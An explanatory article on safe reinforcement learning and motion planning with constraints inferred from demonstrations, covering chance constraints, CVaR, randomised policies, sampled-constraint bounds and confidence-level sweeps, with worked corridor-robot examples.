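# Choosing the risk level for planning with inferred constraints: the trade-off between caution and violations

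## What the risk level controls when constraints are inferred

Planning with inferred constraints means choosing actions for a robot or other automated agent that must estimate some of its rules from examples because nobody has written them all down. A typical example is the safe gap between cars on a motorway merge, which can be smaller in slow, congested traffic but must be larger in fast traffic in bad weather (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). An engineer would struggle to list every combination, but competent drivers keep the rule anyway, so recordings of their driving contain information about it. An *inferred constraint* is a rule about forbidden states or actions that the agent estimates from such demonstrations, or from labels that people give to behaviour.

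The estimate is always uncertain. A planner that avoids everything the rule might forbid gets little done, while one that trusts its best guess will break the real rule whenever the guess is too lenient. The *risk level* is the share of probability that the planner need not guard against, and it sets where the planner operates between these two extremes.

### Reward, cost and budget

The agent moves through a sequence of states and takes an action in each. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Every step earns a *reward*, a number that measures progress on the task, and may also incur a *cost*, a number that measures violation of a constraint. For example, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang et al., 2026) assigns a cost of 1 to each time step a robot spends within half a metre of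 an obstacle, and 0 to every other step.

The constrained decision problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget b:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

Here r and c are the reward and cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. If costs are never negative, a budget of zero makes the constraint hard, because no run may incur any cost. A budget above zero makes it soft, because some runs can exceed the budget if others stay far enough below it. A soft budget can therefore allow a high-cost accident if it is rare enough, which is the main objection to budgets on average cost.

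### How behaviour reveals a rule

Liu and colleagues give the example of an expert who knows the area and always takes a route worth 9 units of reward, although another route to the same goal is worth 10. If the reward figures are right and the expert is competent, something on the better route must be off limits. The method uses forgone reward in a demonstration as evidence of a constraint, so it needs a known reward function. It also needs a near-optimal expert, because a lazy or confused expert forgoes reward too.

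A penalty could also explain the expert's behaviour, instead of a rule. A penalty of 1.5 on the better route would lower its value to 8.5, enough to justify the expert's choice. But where the alternative route is worth only 8, an agent that learned the penalty takes the forbidden route, because 8.5 is more than 8, while an agent that learned the constraint still avoids it. This difference is the reason to infer constraints when the rule is about safety.

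Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into probabilities. They model the expert as noisily optimal, so the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its reward, or zero if the path breaks a constraint. Adding a constraint removes some paths from the model and spreads their probability over the rest, which makes the demonstrations more likely. The increase is largest when the removed paths had high rewards, so the best-supported constraint is the one that forbids the most high-reward behaviour without forbidding anything the expert did.

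Their example is a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h, fitted to a road where nobody exceeds 100. A limit of 100 explains the data well. A limit of 105 explains them slightly less well, because we would then expect a few drivers to have gone 103, but the data don't rule it out. A recording of someone driving at 98 does rule out a limit of 95. So demonstrations establish what is permitted but only suggest what is forbidden. A more recent paper, *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), tries to improve the evidence about what is forbidden. It uses a learned model of the robot's motion to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's, and treats that behaviour as synthetic examples of what the rule forbids.

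### Why a distribution and not a single rule

Even good data are consistent with many possible constraints. Liu and colleagues show one expert path that three different forbidden regions could each explain. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, note that the set of possible constraints is often infinite. They argue that the safe approach of obeying all of them at once usually fails. For a robot arm in a cluttered home, the demonstrations would have to press against every obstacle before any new motion was guaranteed safe. The region that is safe under every candidate constraint can be tiny, or split into pieces with no path between them.

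The agent can instead assign a probability to each candidate constraint. The set of these probabilities after the agent has seen the data is called the *posterior*. Bayes' rule produces it by multiplying each constraint's prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that constraint, then rescaling so that the total is 1. In the 2020 method, a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint for which it is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the path would improve it. Updating therefore removes the constraints that fail this test and rescales the rest. If one of four equally likely candidates is removed, each remaining constraint has probability one third. Under Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, the remaining constraints would have unequal probabilities. The posterior thus depends on the model of the expert as well as on the demonstrations.

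When the rule is a continuous boundary, a common tool is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, sample several complete boundaries from a single Gaussian process posterior. Where these boundaries differ, the demonstrations don't determine where the true boundary lies, so the algorithm requests new demonstrations with start and end points chosen to make them pass through those areas.

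Many methods compute a posterior over constraints and then plan with its mean. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that the mean constraint is not guaranteed to be as strict as the true one and does not respond properly to the amount of data. Their method takes a confidence level from the user and returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. With more demonstrations, the same confidence level permits a looser constraint.

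### A robot and a limit it cannot see

For example, a robot might drive along a straight corridor, earning one unit of reward per metre. It must not cross a limit somewhere ahead that it cannot see. Its belief about the limit's position, inferred from demonstrations, is a normal distribution with mean 10 m and standard deviation 2 m. A plan is a stopping point x, which earns x units of reward.

Planning with the mean constraint sends the robot to 10 m, where it breaks the rule with probability one half.

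A *chance constraint* replaces the mean with a stated probability. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, write it in the form:

Pr(the plan satisfies the true constraint) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability comes from the posterior and δ is the risk level. At δ = 0.05 the robot may stop no further than 6.7 m, because 5% of its belief puts the limit closer than that.

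The chance constraint counts violations and ignores their size. Crossing by a centimetre and crossing by three metres weigh the same. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost in the worst δ share of cases, and a CVaR constraint keeps that average within the budget:

CVaR_δ(C) = min over u of { u + E[max(C − u, 0)] / δ } ≤ b

C is the total cost, and the minimizing u is the threshold at which the worst δ share of cases begins. At δ = 1, that share includes every case, so the formula gives the expected cost. As δ approaches zero, the formula's value approaches the cost of the worst possible outcome.

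Suppose the robot's cost is the number of metres it travels past the limit, negative if it stops short. In the least favourable 5% of the robot's belief, the limit averages 5.9 m. With δ = 0.05 and a budget of zero, the robot must stop at 5.9 m, well short of the 6.7 m that the chance constraint allowed. If the budget rises to one metre and δ stays at 0.05, the robot may go to 6.9 m, slightly past the chance-constrained plan.

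### The budget is a different setting

A report needs to give both the cost budget and the risk level δ to specify a planner, because the average cost over the worst fraction δ of cases must stay within the budget. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a grid maze with a long route of fixed cost 4 and a short, better-rewarded route that costs 2 normally and 20 if a guard is present. It sets the budget to 5 and δ to 0.05. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route costs 4.7 on average, which fits the budget, but 20 in the worst 5% of cases, which does not. These figures imply that the short route becomes acceptable at a budget of 5 only once δ reaches 0.9. If the budget rises to 20, the route is acceptable at every δ.

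The maze and the corridor also differ in their source of uncertainty. The maze's guard is redrawn at random every episode, while the corridor's limit is fixed but unknown. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes the randomness of events (aleatoric uncertainty) from ignorance of the true model (epistemic uncertainty) and applies CVaR to both together. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a version of CVaR for epistemic uncertainty alone, which takes the expected return within each possible model and then averages over the worst share of the belief.

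This choice matters a great deal for inferred constraints because a planner can apply a strict CVaR to random events while treating its single best guess at the constraint as fact. In the corridor, where the robot's motion has no randomness, that planner would drive to 10 m at any δ.

### One symbol, opposite meanings

Papers define the risk level in incompatible ways. He and colleagues train with α = 0.9, meaning that CVaR averages over the worst tenth of episodes, and they warn that some other papers write the same setting as α = 0.1. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) also uses α near 1 for extreme caution. McCarthy and colleagues define α as the share of worst cases, but some later formulas in the same paper average over the top 1 − α. Under those formulas, α = 0.05 would mean the worst 95% of cases. They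 intend the worst 5%, because they say the agent in their experiment should meet the threshold in 95% of episodes.

From here on the risk level is always δ, and smaller means more cautious. The confidence level is 1 − δ.

| Work | Symbol for risk or confidence | Conversion | Symbol for the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | α = 0.9 | δ = 1 − α = 0.1 | b |
| Ying and colleagues | α | δ = 1 − α | β (a floor on reward) |
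| McCarthy and colleagues | α = 0.05 | δ = α = 0.05 | c |
| Subramanian and colleagues | λ, e.g. 90% | δ = 1 − λ = 0.1 | ε |
| Chou and colleagues (2020) | ε | δ = ε | none |
| Chou and colleagues (2021) | δ | δ | none |

The letter ε is the most confusing entry because it stands for a budget in one row and a risk level in another. Converting Subramanian and colleagues' λ also takes some care, because it is the confidence that the inferred constraint is strict enough. A plan can still be safe if that constraint is too lax only in places the plan never goes.

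### What goes on the axes

Replanning with different values of δ gives a series of plans, each with an expected reward and a violation rate. The *frontier* is the curve showing the highest expected reward attainable at each violation rate, with violation rate on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. It runs from cautious plans that earn little reward to riskier plans that often violate the constraint.

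Two quantities could go on the horizontal axis. The violation probability under the posterior is available before the robot moves, and is 5% for a stop at 6.7 m. The *realised violation rate* is how often the policy breaks the true constraint when it runs. In any one corridor the limit is fixed, so a robot that stops at 6.7 m breaks the rule every time if the limit is at 6 m and never if it is at 9 m. The realised rate can therefore match the 5% only across many corridors with different limits. Chou, Wang and Berenson get their guarantee by assuming that the true constraint is a random draw from the Gaussian process they fit. If real limits vary more widely than the posterior predicts, the realised rate at a cautious setting will be higher than δ. A risk level is *calibrated* when it matches the realised rate over the cases it is meant to cover.

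## Predicting the curve before running anything

The corridor robot decides only where to stop, so a formula can describe its whole frontier. A user can use the formula to work out what a change in δ would gain before the robot moves.

### The corridor in closed form

Let z be the normal quantile at 1 − δ, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. The robot's belief puts the limit closer than 10 − 2z metres with probability δ. Every metre earns reward, so under a chance constraint the robot drives exactly that far:

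x = 10 − 2z

At δ = 10%, z is 1.28 and the robot stops at 7.44 m.

Under a CVaR constraint on overshoot with a budget of zero, the robot stops at the average position of the limit over the closest δ share of its belief. The average of a standard normal variable over its lowest δ share is −φ(z)/δ, where φ is the bell-curve density. (The derivative of φ(t) is −tφ(t), so the integral of tφ(t) up to −z is −φ(z), and dividing by δ turns the integral into an average.) The stopping point is therefore:

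x = 10 − 2φ(z)/δ

| δ | Stop under the chance constraint | Stop under CVaR | Posterior chance of crossing at the CVaR stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10.00 m | 8.40 m | 21% |
| 30% | 8.95 m | 7.68 m | 12% |
| 10% | 7.44 m | 6.49 m | 4.0% |
| 1% | 5.35 m | 4.67 m | 0.38% |
| 0.1% | 3.82 m | 3.27 m | 0.04% |

CVaR is stricter at the same δ because the chance constraint depends only on the cost at which the worst δ share of outcomes begins, while CVaR averages the costs beyond that point, and this average is at least as high as the cost where the share begins. With a budget of zero, a plan that passes the CVaR test at δ therefore also passes the chance constraint at δ, for any distribution of cost.

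Both rules still give the same trade-off curve here. A stop at 7.44 m earns 7.44 units and has a 10% chance of crossing, whichever rule produced it. At the same δ, switching to CVaR moves the robot down the curve, to about two fifths of the violation probability. A CVaR planner would need δ near 25% to cross as often as a 10% chance constraint allows. In more complex problems, the rules can disagree about which plan is best, because only CVaR accounts for the size of a violation.

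Planners for realistic tasks use the same shortcut. *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Sjölund, 2023) approximates the future cost of an action by a normal distribution, so that its CVaR is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The correct multiple is φ(z)/δ, which is 1.75 at δ = 10%. The printed formula instead evaluates the density and the cumulative distribution at δ itself, which gives 0.74. Using that multiple in the corridor example would send the robot to 8.5 m when it should stop at 6.5 m.

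The formula also predicts how much the robot gains from better information. Suppose more demonstrations halve the standard deviation of the belief to 1 m and leave the mean unchanged. At δ = 1%, the robot's stopping point moves from 5.35 m to 7.67 m, a bigger gain than it would get from accepting ten times the risk with the old belief.

### Why the best reward cannot fall as δ rises

Most planning problems have no closed form, but in all of them, as in the corridor, raising δ never makes the best plan worse. A plan with at most a 1% chance of violation also has at most a 5% chance. Raising δ from 1% to 5% therefore keeps every plan that the planner could already use and may add others, so the best available plan is at least as good as before. The argument works for CVaR too, because widening the worst share brings milder cases into the average, so the average cost cannot rise. Campi and Garatti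 (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, use this property to adjust δ and trade robustness for performance.

The proof assumes that the candidate plans, the belief and the reward function stay fixed while δ changes, and that the planner finds the best allowed plan. If a measured curve dips as δ rises, one of those assumptions has failed or the measurement is noisy. The proof also applies only to the reward the model predicts, and a real robot that breaks the true constraint may receive less.

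### Steps in the curve

The corridor's curve is smooth because the robot can stop anywhere, not because the argument requires it. When a robot has to pick one of a few routes, the curve is a step function.

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with only two paths. Path A has an expected cost of 20 and a 0.5% chance of failure. Path B has an expected cost of 10 and a 1.5% chance of failure. If δ is below 0.5%, the planner can't use either path. It takes path A when δ is at least 0.5% but below 1.5%, and path B from 1.5% up. Raising δ from 0.6% to 1.4% therefore doesn't change the plan, but raising it to 1.5% halves the expected cost.

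Randomising between paths A and B replaces the step with a straight line. At δ = 1%, a planner can choose the path by tossing a fair coin, which gives an expected cost of 15 and an overall chance of failure of exactly 1%. Weighting the coin differently gives the other points on the line. In general, randomising lifts the frontier to the tightest concave curve that lies on or above it. Ono and colleagues show that the gain equals the duality gap, and that a problem with one risk constraint never needs to mix more than two plans.

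In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to policies that toss a coin at every state rather than once at the start. Under mild continuity assumptions, some optimal policy chooses between at most two actions in each state. They also show that randomising over trained policies strictly helps wherever the best deterministic reward, plotted against δ, curves upwards. At δ = 0, a deterministic policy is good enough.

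### Who meets the riskier plan

If every plan in a mixture met the risk limit by itself, the best of them would do at least as well as the mixture. Randomising can therefore beat the best allowed plan only by sometimes running a plan that exceeds the limit. In the example above, half of all runs carry a 1.5% risk even though the limit is 1%.

The share can be much larger. In a grid-world path-planning test with a 2% risk limit, Ono and colleagues compute a mixture that 83% of the time takes a short path with a 2.28% chance of hitting an obstacle, and otherwise takes a longer path with a 0.64% chance. The average path length falls from 130.8 to 104.2, and the average risk is exactly 2%. But in five runs out of six the chosen path's risk is above the limit, and anyone who knew which path had been drawn would know this. The problem is clearer in a one-off mission. Ono and colleagues report that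 operators of the Mars Exploration Rovers required a landing success probability of at least 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. A team that chose randomly between two descent plans could meet such a requirement before the draw and then have to command a descent that fails it.

Randomising has a further problem when the constraint is inferred. In the corridor, mixing stopping points short of 10 m gains nothing, because the frontier bends downwards there. But suppose the corridor is 100 m long and δ is 5%. The robot could stop at 5.35 m in 96% of runs and drive the full 100 m in the other 4%. The posterior chance of crossing the limit is then 4.96%, which is within δ, and the expected reward is 9.1 units, compared with 6.7 for the best fixed stop. A robot that always stops at 6.7 m crosses the limit only in some corridors, but the randomised robot crosses it in at least 4% of runs in *every*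 corridor, and by about 90 m. The risk allowance was meant to cover uncertainty about where the limit is, but the randomised plan uses it for violations that are certain to happen whenever the robot drives the full length.

A CVaR constraint with a budget of zero rejects this plan if it averages over the coin as well as the belief, because the average overshoot in the worst 5% of cases is more than 70 m. A designer can also forbid randomising, which seems the better default when people share the space, especially as the gains are often small. Ono and colleagues tested 200 problems with randomly placed obstacles, and randomising improved only 37 of them, often marginally.

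Requiring a deterministic policy makes planning computationally harder in some cases. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for near-optimal deterministic policies under several kinds of constraint, including limits on average cost and constraints that must hold almost surely. But *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) proves that finding the exact best deterministic policy under a chance constraint on total discounted cost is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. The paper also provides a test problem small enough to enumerate.

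### A staircase with 256 policies

Lu and Yi's agent passes through eight decision points. At each one, a safe action earns 0.45 and has a 0.2% chance of leading to a bad state. A risky action earns between 0.72 and 0.87, and its chance of leading to the bad state ranges from 1.4% at the first decision point to 4.0% at the last. The constraint caps the chance of a costly visit to the bad state at 13%. Because the agent knows the cost of every state, the 13% reflects chance in individual runs rather than uncertainty about the constraint. The frontier has the same shape whichever of the two the probability describes.

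Two actions at eight points make 256 deterministic policies. From the published parameters, always playing safe earns about 3.16 with a 1.7% violation rate, and always taking the risk earns about 5.10 with a rate of 20.6%. The interesting part is near the limit:

| Policy | Violation rate | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best deterministic policy within the limit | 12.8% | 4.404 |
| Best randomised policy found by numerical search | 13.0% | 4.510 |
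| Last policy from training | 12.8% | 4.362 |
| Policy selected and validated | 12.6% | 4.295 |

The best deterministic return rises unevenly with the limit. Raising the limit from 13% to 14% would add only 0.03, but at 14.1% a policy that takes the risk at the first six decision points becomes available, and the return jumps to 4.603. Choosing at random, with that policy used 61% of the time and one with an 11.3% violation rate used otherwise, gives the randomised return of 4.510 and a violation rate of exactly 13%.

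Lu and Yi trained the last two policies in the table by policy gradient, which improves a policy in small steps from simulated runs. They aimed for 12.3% instead of 13% to leave a margin for errors in optimisation and measurement. Near the limit, the randomised frontier rises by about 0.085 for each percentage point of violation, so the margin of 0.7 points would have lowered a perfect optimiser's result by about 0.06. The selected policy fell 0.215 short of the randomised reference, so less than a third of the loss came from the margin and most of it came from imperfect optimisation. Lu and Yi selected the policy at random from the training run because the convergence guarantee covers a policy chosen that way. This accounts for part of the optimisation loss, since the selected policy earned 0.067 less than the last one.

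A margin can also cause only a small loss on a staircase, if another step lies just below the one it removes. In a separate experiment, Lu and Yi selected among the 256 deterministic policies using estimated transition probabilities and a tightened limit of 12.74%. This limit excludes the best policy, at 12.8%, no matter how much data the agent collects. With eight million samples for each state and action, the selected policies averaged 4.400, a loss of 0.004.

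A smaller margin requires more data. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) bound how far estimation error can push a policy past its constraint during training, and note that tightening the constraint by that amount restores exact satisfaction with high probability. The sampling part of the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of simulated runs, and the part from biased estimators does not shrink with more runs. In Lu and Yi's validation step, 602,267 fresh runs supported a margin parameter of 0.35 percentage points, and the training margin was twice that. Halving both would recover roughly 0.03 of return at best and require about 2.4 million validation runs.

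A convenient substitute for the chance constraint can reduce the return more than the margin does. If costs are never negative, the probability that the total exceeds a threshold d is at most the average total cost divided by d. Keeping that average below δ × d therefore guarantees the chance constraint, and average costs are far easier to plan with. But Mestres and colleagues stress that the two requirements are not equivalent, and the substitute can rule out plans that satisfy the chance constraint. In the eight-decision problem, it limited the average return to 3.908, about 11% below the best deterministic policy. The loss depends on the problem, and it was small when Lu and Yi controlled a battery in a simulated power network, where the best policy under the substitute earned 4.455 against 4.464.

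### The price of robustness

Two results from optimisation give bounds on violation without enumerating policies. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, study linear constraints with uncertain numbers in them, such as a deadline for a list of tasks whose durations may vary. Suppose that n of the numbers are uncertain and that each can differ from its nominal value by at most a known amount. Full protection assumes that all n take their worst values together. Bertsimas and Sim choose a number Γ between 0 and n, and protect the plan against any Γ of them doing so. If the deviations are independent and symmetric around zero, then:

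Pr(violation) ≤ exp(−Γ² / 2n)

The price of robustness is how much less reward a robust plan earns than one based on the nominal values. For example, if each of 100 tasks may run up to a minute early or late, full protection sets aside 100 spare minutes. Setting Γ to 31 requires only 31 spare minutes and keeps the probability of missing the deadline to at most about 0.8%, so the other 69 minutes cover delays that almost never happen.

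The result in that example depends almost entirely on independence, which is the assumption most likely to fail when constraints are inferred. An agent that estimates 100 safety margins from the same few demonstrations may get them all wrong in the same direction, for instance because the demonstrator was unusually bold. If all 100 tasks are equally likely to run a minute late together or a minute early together, 31 spare minutes will be too few half the time.

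### Discarding sampled constraints

Campi and Garatti's method needs no independence between the numbers inside a constraint. It draws N complete constraints independently from one distribution, which for an inferred constraint can be the posterior. The planner then throws away k of the samples, by any rule it likes, and finds the best plan that satisfies the rest. Throwing away more samples improves the reward and weakens the guarantee. With d decision variables, the plan's true violation probability under that distribution is at most δ, with confidence at least 1 − β, whenever:

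binom(k + d − 1, k) × Σ binom(N, i) δⁱ (1 − δ)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

The sum runs over i from 0 to k + d − 1, and binom(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the paper, δ denotes a sampled constraint and ε denotes the risk level. The confidence 1 − β accounts for the chance of drawing unrepresentative samples and is separate from the risk level.

The corridor has d = 1, so the robot draws N possible limits from its belief, ignores the k nearest, and stops at the next one. Campi and Garatti work through a one-dimensional example of the same form with δ = 20%. Drawing 15 samples and discarding none gives a plan that meets the 20% level with about 96% confidence, as does drawing 552 and discarding 93. On average, the corridor robot would stop at about 6.5 m with the small sample and about 8.1 m with the large one, against an exact answer of 8.3 m. Keeping every constraint from a small sample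 is a valid way to be safe, but it stops the robot almost 2 m earlier than the 20% level requires.

There is also a bound on how much reward the method can lose. If the planner discards the k samples whose removal helps most, its plan earns at least as much reward as the exact optimum at a slightly stricter risk level, again with a stated confidence. With 552 samples and 93 discards, the plan has an 86% probability of both meeting the 20% risk level and matching or beating the exact optimum for 15%. In the corridor, such a plan stops between 7.9 m and 8.3 m.

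A larger example shows a trade-off curve that a user can inspect before choosing. Campi and Garatti fit a cubic curve to 2,000 data points and surround it with a band of constant height that should contain the next point. Each data point is a constraint, and a narrower band makes a sharper prediction. These are some of the choices, with β set to one in ten billion for each:

| Points discarded | Height of the band | Guaranteed bound on missing the next point |
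| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 6.8% |
| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

Discarding the first ten points, half a percent of the data, shrinks the band by 29%. Discarding the next 80 shrinks it by about half again. The guarantees hold for all the rows at once because the chances of failure add up. The user may therefore pick a row after seeing the whole table. The guarantees are also conservative, since discarding 4.5% of the points gives a guarantee of 9.7%. This gap narrows as N grows.

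A robot planner can easily break the theorem's assumptions. The constraints must be convex, which means that any blend of two allowed plans is also allowed. Steering around an obstacle breaks this assumption because the planner may pass on the left or the right, but the average of those two plans hits the obstacle. Every finite set of sampled constraints must also allow at least one plan, and inferred constraints can break this assumption because the candidates can jointly block every path to the goal. Finally, there must be a single best plan for each set, and the final plan must violate all the samples that the planner discarded.

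When the planning problem is not convex, a planner can still check a finished plan against a fresh batch of posterior samples. Because the plan was made without those samples, the number it violates follows a binomial distribution whatever the shape of the constraints. That number gives an upper confidence bound on the plan's violation probability under the belief.

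## Running the sweep on inferred constraints

Most learned constraints have no formula like the corridor's, so finding the trade-off curve requires a *sweep*, which means training or planning at several risk levels and measuring reward and violations at each one. Few researchers have published a sweep for inferred constraints. The clearest is by Subramanian and colleagues, whose method takes the confidence level λ = 1 − δ as an input.

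### How the confidence level enters the constraint

Subramanian and colleagues describe the feasibility φ of a trajectory as the share of people who would judge it safe. If 80% of drivers would accept a particular lane change, its feasibility is 0.8. A limited set of demonstrations can't determine this number exactly, so the method represents it with a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each of the distribution's two parameters gives one count of evidence that the trajectory is feasible and another that it is infeasible.

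The counts come from a neural network that compares the trajectory with each demonstration and outputs two values between 0 and 1, one for feasible and one for infeasible. The confidence level λ then determines φ*, the 1 − λ quantile of the distribution, so the true feasibility exceeds φ* with probability λ.

Suppose a trajectory receives nine full votes for feasible and none against. The parameters are then 10 and 1, and φ* is (1 − λ) to the power 1/10, which gives 0.93 at 50% confidence and 0.79 at 90%. With 27 votes in favour, φ* at 90% confidence rises to 0.92, so tripling the evidence almost offsets the effect of the stricter level.

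The algorithm starts with a random policy and a random network, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest reward, plus a small bonus for randomness, whose expected constraint cost stays within a budget slightly above zero. The cost of a trajectory is 1 − φ*. The experiments use PPO-Lagrange, a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the penalty on cost for as long as the policy exceeds the budget.
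2. Adjust the network to make the demonstrations more likely, using φ* as the feasibility. This raises φ* on the demonstrations and lowers it on the current policy's own behaviour. When the two match, the adjustments cancel out.
3. Recompute φ* at confidence λ for the next round.

The first step of the published pseudocode contains a mistake. It places an upper limit on the expected φ*, which would push the policy towards infeasible behaviour if reimplemented as written. Under the paper's definition of cost, the limit has to apply to 1 − φ*.

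### The Blocked Walker sweep

The sweep uses Blocked Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that must not retreat past a fixed point behind it. Random noise disturbs every step. Subramanian and colleagues trained the method at confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, each time with 150 demonstrations from a simulated expert trained with the true constraint. They repeated every experiment 50 times with different random seeds. As the confidence level rose, the violation rate and the reward both fell.

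The fall in reward is an empirical finding, because the proof that extra caution can't raise the best attainable reward assumes a fixed belief. Here λ is part of the likelihood in the second step, so each level trains a different network, which represents a different belief. The sweep also takes a lot of computation, since each new level requires training from scratch. The experiments in this simulator took 80 hours on average, on a machine with two data-centre GPUs.

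The four levels cover less of the curve than they seem to. At the lowest, the corridor robot would go to about 11 m, further than it would if it planned with the mean constraint, and the highest still leaves a 10% risk. A user with a safety-critical application would probably want results at 95% or 99%, which the sweep doesn't include.

Subramanian and colleagues found that setting λ to 70–80% gave the best balance between violations and reward in their simulated robot tasks. They could judge this because the simulator contains the true constraint and counts every violation. Someone who has only demonstrations can't tune λ this way. Violations in these simulated tasks also harm nobody, so the results are weak evidence about where to set λ for a car.

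### Reward on violation-free runs

The reward in these experiments is the total that the agent collects in trajectories without a violation. This choice can change the shape of the curve. The corridor shows how, if a run that crosses the limit scores zero and the robot's belief is correct:

| Confidence level | Stopping point | Average reward, all runs | Average reward, violating runs scored as zero |
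| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 11.05 m | 11.05 | 3.31 |
| 50% | 10.00 m | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| 70% | 8.95 m | 8.95 | 6.27 |
| 90% | 7.44 m | 7.44 | 6.69 |
| 99% | 5.35 m | 5.35 | 5.29 |

Over all runs, reward falls steadily as confidence increases. In the last column, which scores violating runs as zero, reward rises until about 86% confidence and then falls. The rise comes from this scoring rule, so a reader who sees only that column could wrongly conclude that moderate caution doesn't reduce reward.

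The paper's wording could also mean that the average leaves out violating runs. This would not change the average in the corridor, because every run at a given risk level earns the same reward. In a noisy task, however, the remaining runs would be a selected sample. If the violating runs were the ones that went furthest, leaving them out would lower the reported reward most at the risk levels with the most violations.

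In Blocked Walker, reported reward still fell as confidence rose. Both readings suggest that total reward fell at least as steeply, so the published curve probably understates how much reward is lost to caution. The same bias favours the method in comparisons with rivals that violate the constraint more often, including the comparison that found it earns more reward than they do.

### Adding demonstrations at a fixed level

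A second experiment holds the confidence level at 80% and varies the number of demonstrations. In Blocked Walker, reward rose as the number increased from 100 to 200 to 300, and the violation rate ended below 20% in all three cases. Subramanian and colleagues report the same pattern for three other simulated robots. The exception is Biased Pendulum, where the forbidden side of the track gives more reward and violations stayed high regardless of the number of demonstrations.

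The voting scheme explains why more data helps. With N demonstrations, a trajectory can receive at most N votes in its favour. If the votes simply add up, even a trajectory that resembles every demonstration has a cost of at least 1.6% at 80% confidence when N is 100, and at least 0.5% when N is 300. The budget stays the same, so a larger N leaves the policy more room for less familiar behaviour.

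A user who needs more reward can therefore collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence level. Subramanian and colleagues set reward targets from 1,000 to 2,000 in Blocked Walker and looked for the smallest dataset that reached each one at 80% confidence. Higher targets needed more demonstrations, though the returns probably diminish. If the uncertainty in the corridor started at 2 m with 100 demonstrations and shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, the robot would stop at 8.3 m with 100 demonstrations, 8.8 m with 200 and 9.0 m with 300.

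Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, found nearly the opposite. When they increased the dataset from 40 to 80, 160 and 320 trajectories in two tasks, the trade-off between reward and cost got worse for most of the methods they compared. A person recorded the demonstrations by keyboard. Their own method, SafeQIL, has no confidence level. It learns the value of actions directly and is pessimistic about states unlike the demonstrated ones.

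Their explanation is that the person's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so the larger datasets pair similar situations with conflicting actions. This is plausible, and a fixed simulated expert like the one in Blocked Walker would not drift. But Papadopoulos and Vouros also retuned each method for each dataset. For VICRL, a method that learns a distribution over constraints, they changed a regularisation weight in the constraint model. (They write this weight as δ, but it is not a risk level.) Sorting the VICRL results by weight gives a different picture:

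| Task | Weight | Demonstrations | Reward | Cost per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point robot, reach a goal | 0.1 | 80 | 0.42 | 33.0 |
| | 0.2 | 320 | 12.83 | 54.8 |
| | 0.6 | 40 | 21.87 | 63.0 |
| | 0.7 | 160 | 21.10 | 62.9 |
| Car, push an object | 0.1 | 40 | −9.05 | 55.8 |
| | 0.2 | 320 | −7.17 | 97.1 |
| | 0.4 | 160 | 0.36 | 145.7 |
| | 0.6 | 80 | −0.55 | 195.6 |

Cost follows the regularisation weight closely in both tasks, while the number of demonstrations varies irregularly. For this method, the experiment looks more like an accidental sweep of the weight than a test of dataset size. It can't separate their effects because both changed together. The 2024 experiment is easier to interpret because it kept λ at 80%.

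The same results show how far a learned policy can be from the frontier. In the goal task, the human demonstrator earned a reward of 11.4 with zero cost. SafeQIL, trained on 40 of those demonstrations, earned 5.3 with a cost of 34.2. A sweep of a learned method shows what that method achieves, and a better method might earn more reward with fewer violations at every risk level.

### Comparing strategies

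Chou and colleagues (2020) tested whole planning strategies instead of a range of risk levels. Their planner uses the belief over constraints to minimise either violations or cost. To minimise violations, it looks for the plan that reaches the goal with the smallest δ. To minimise cost, it looks for the plan with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of safety.

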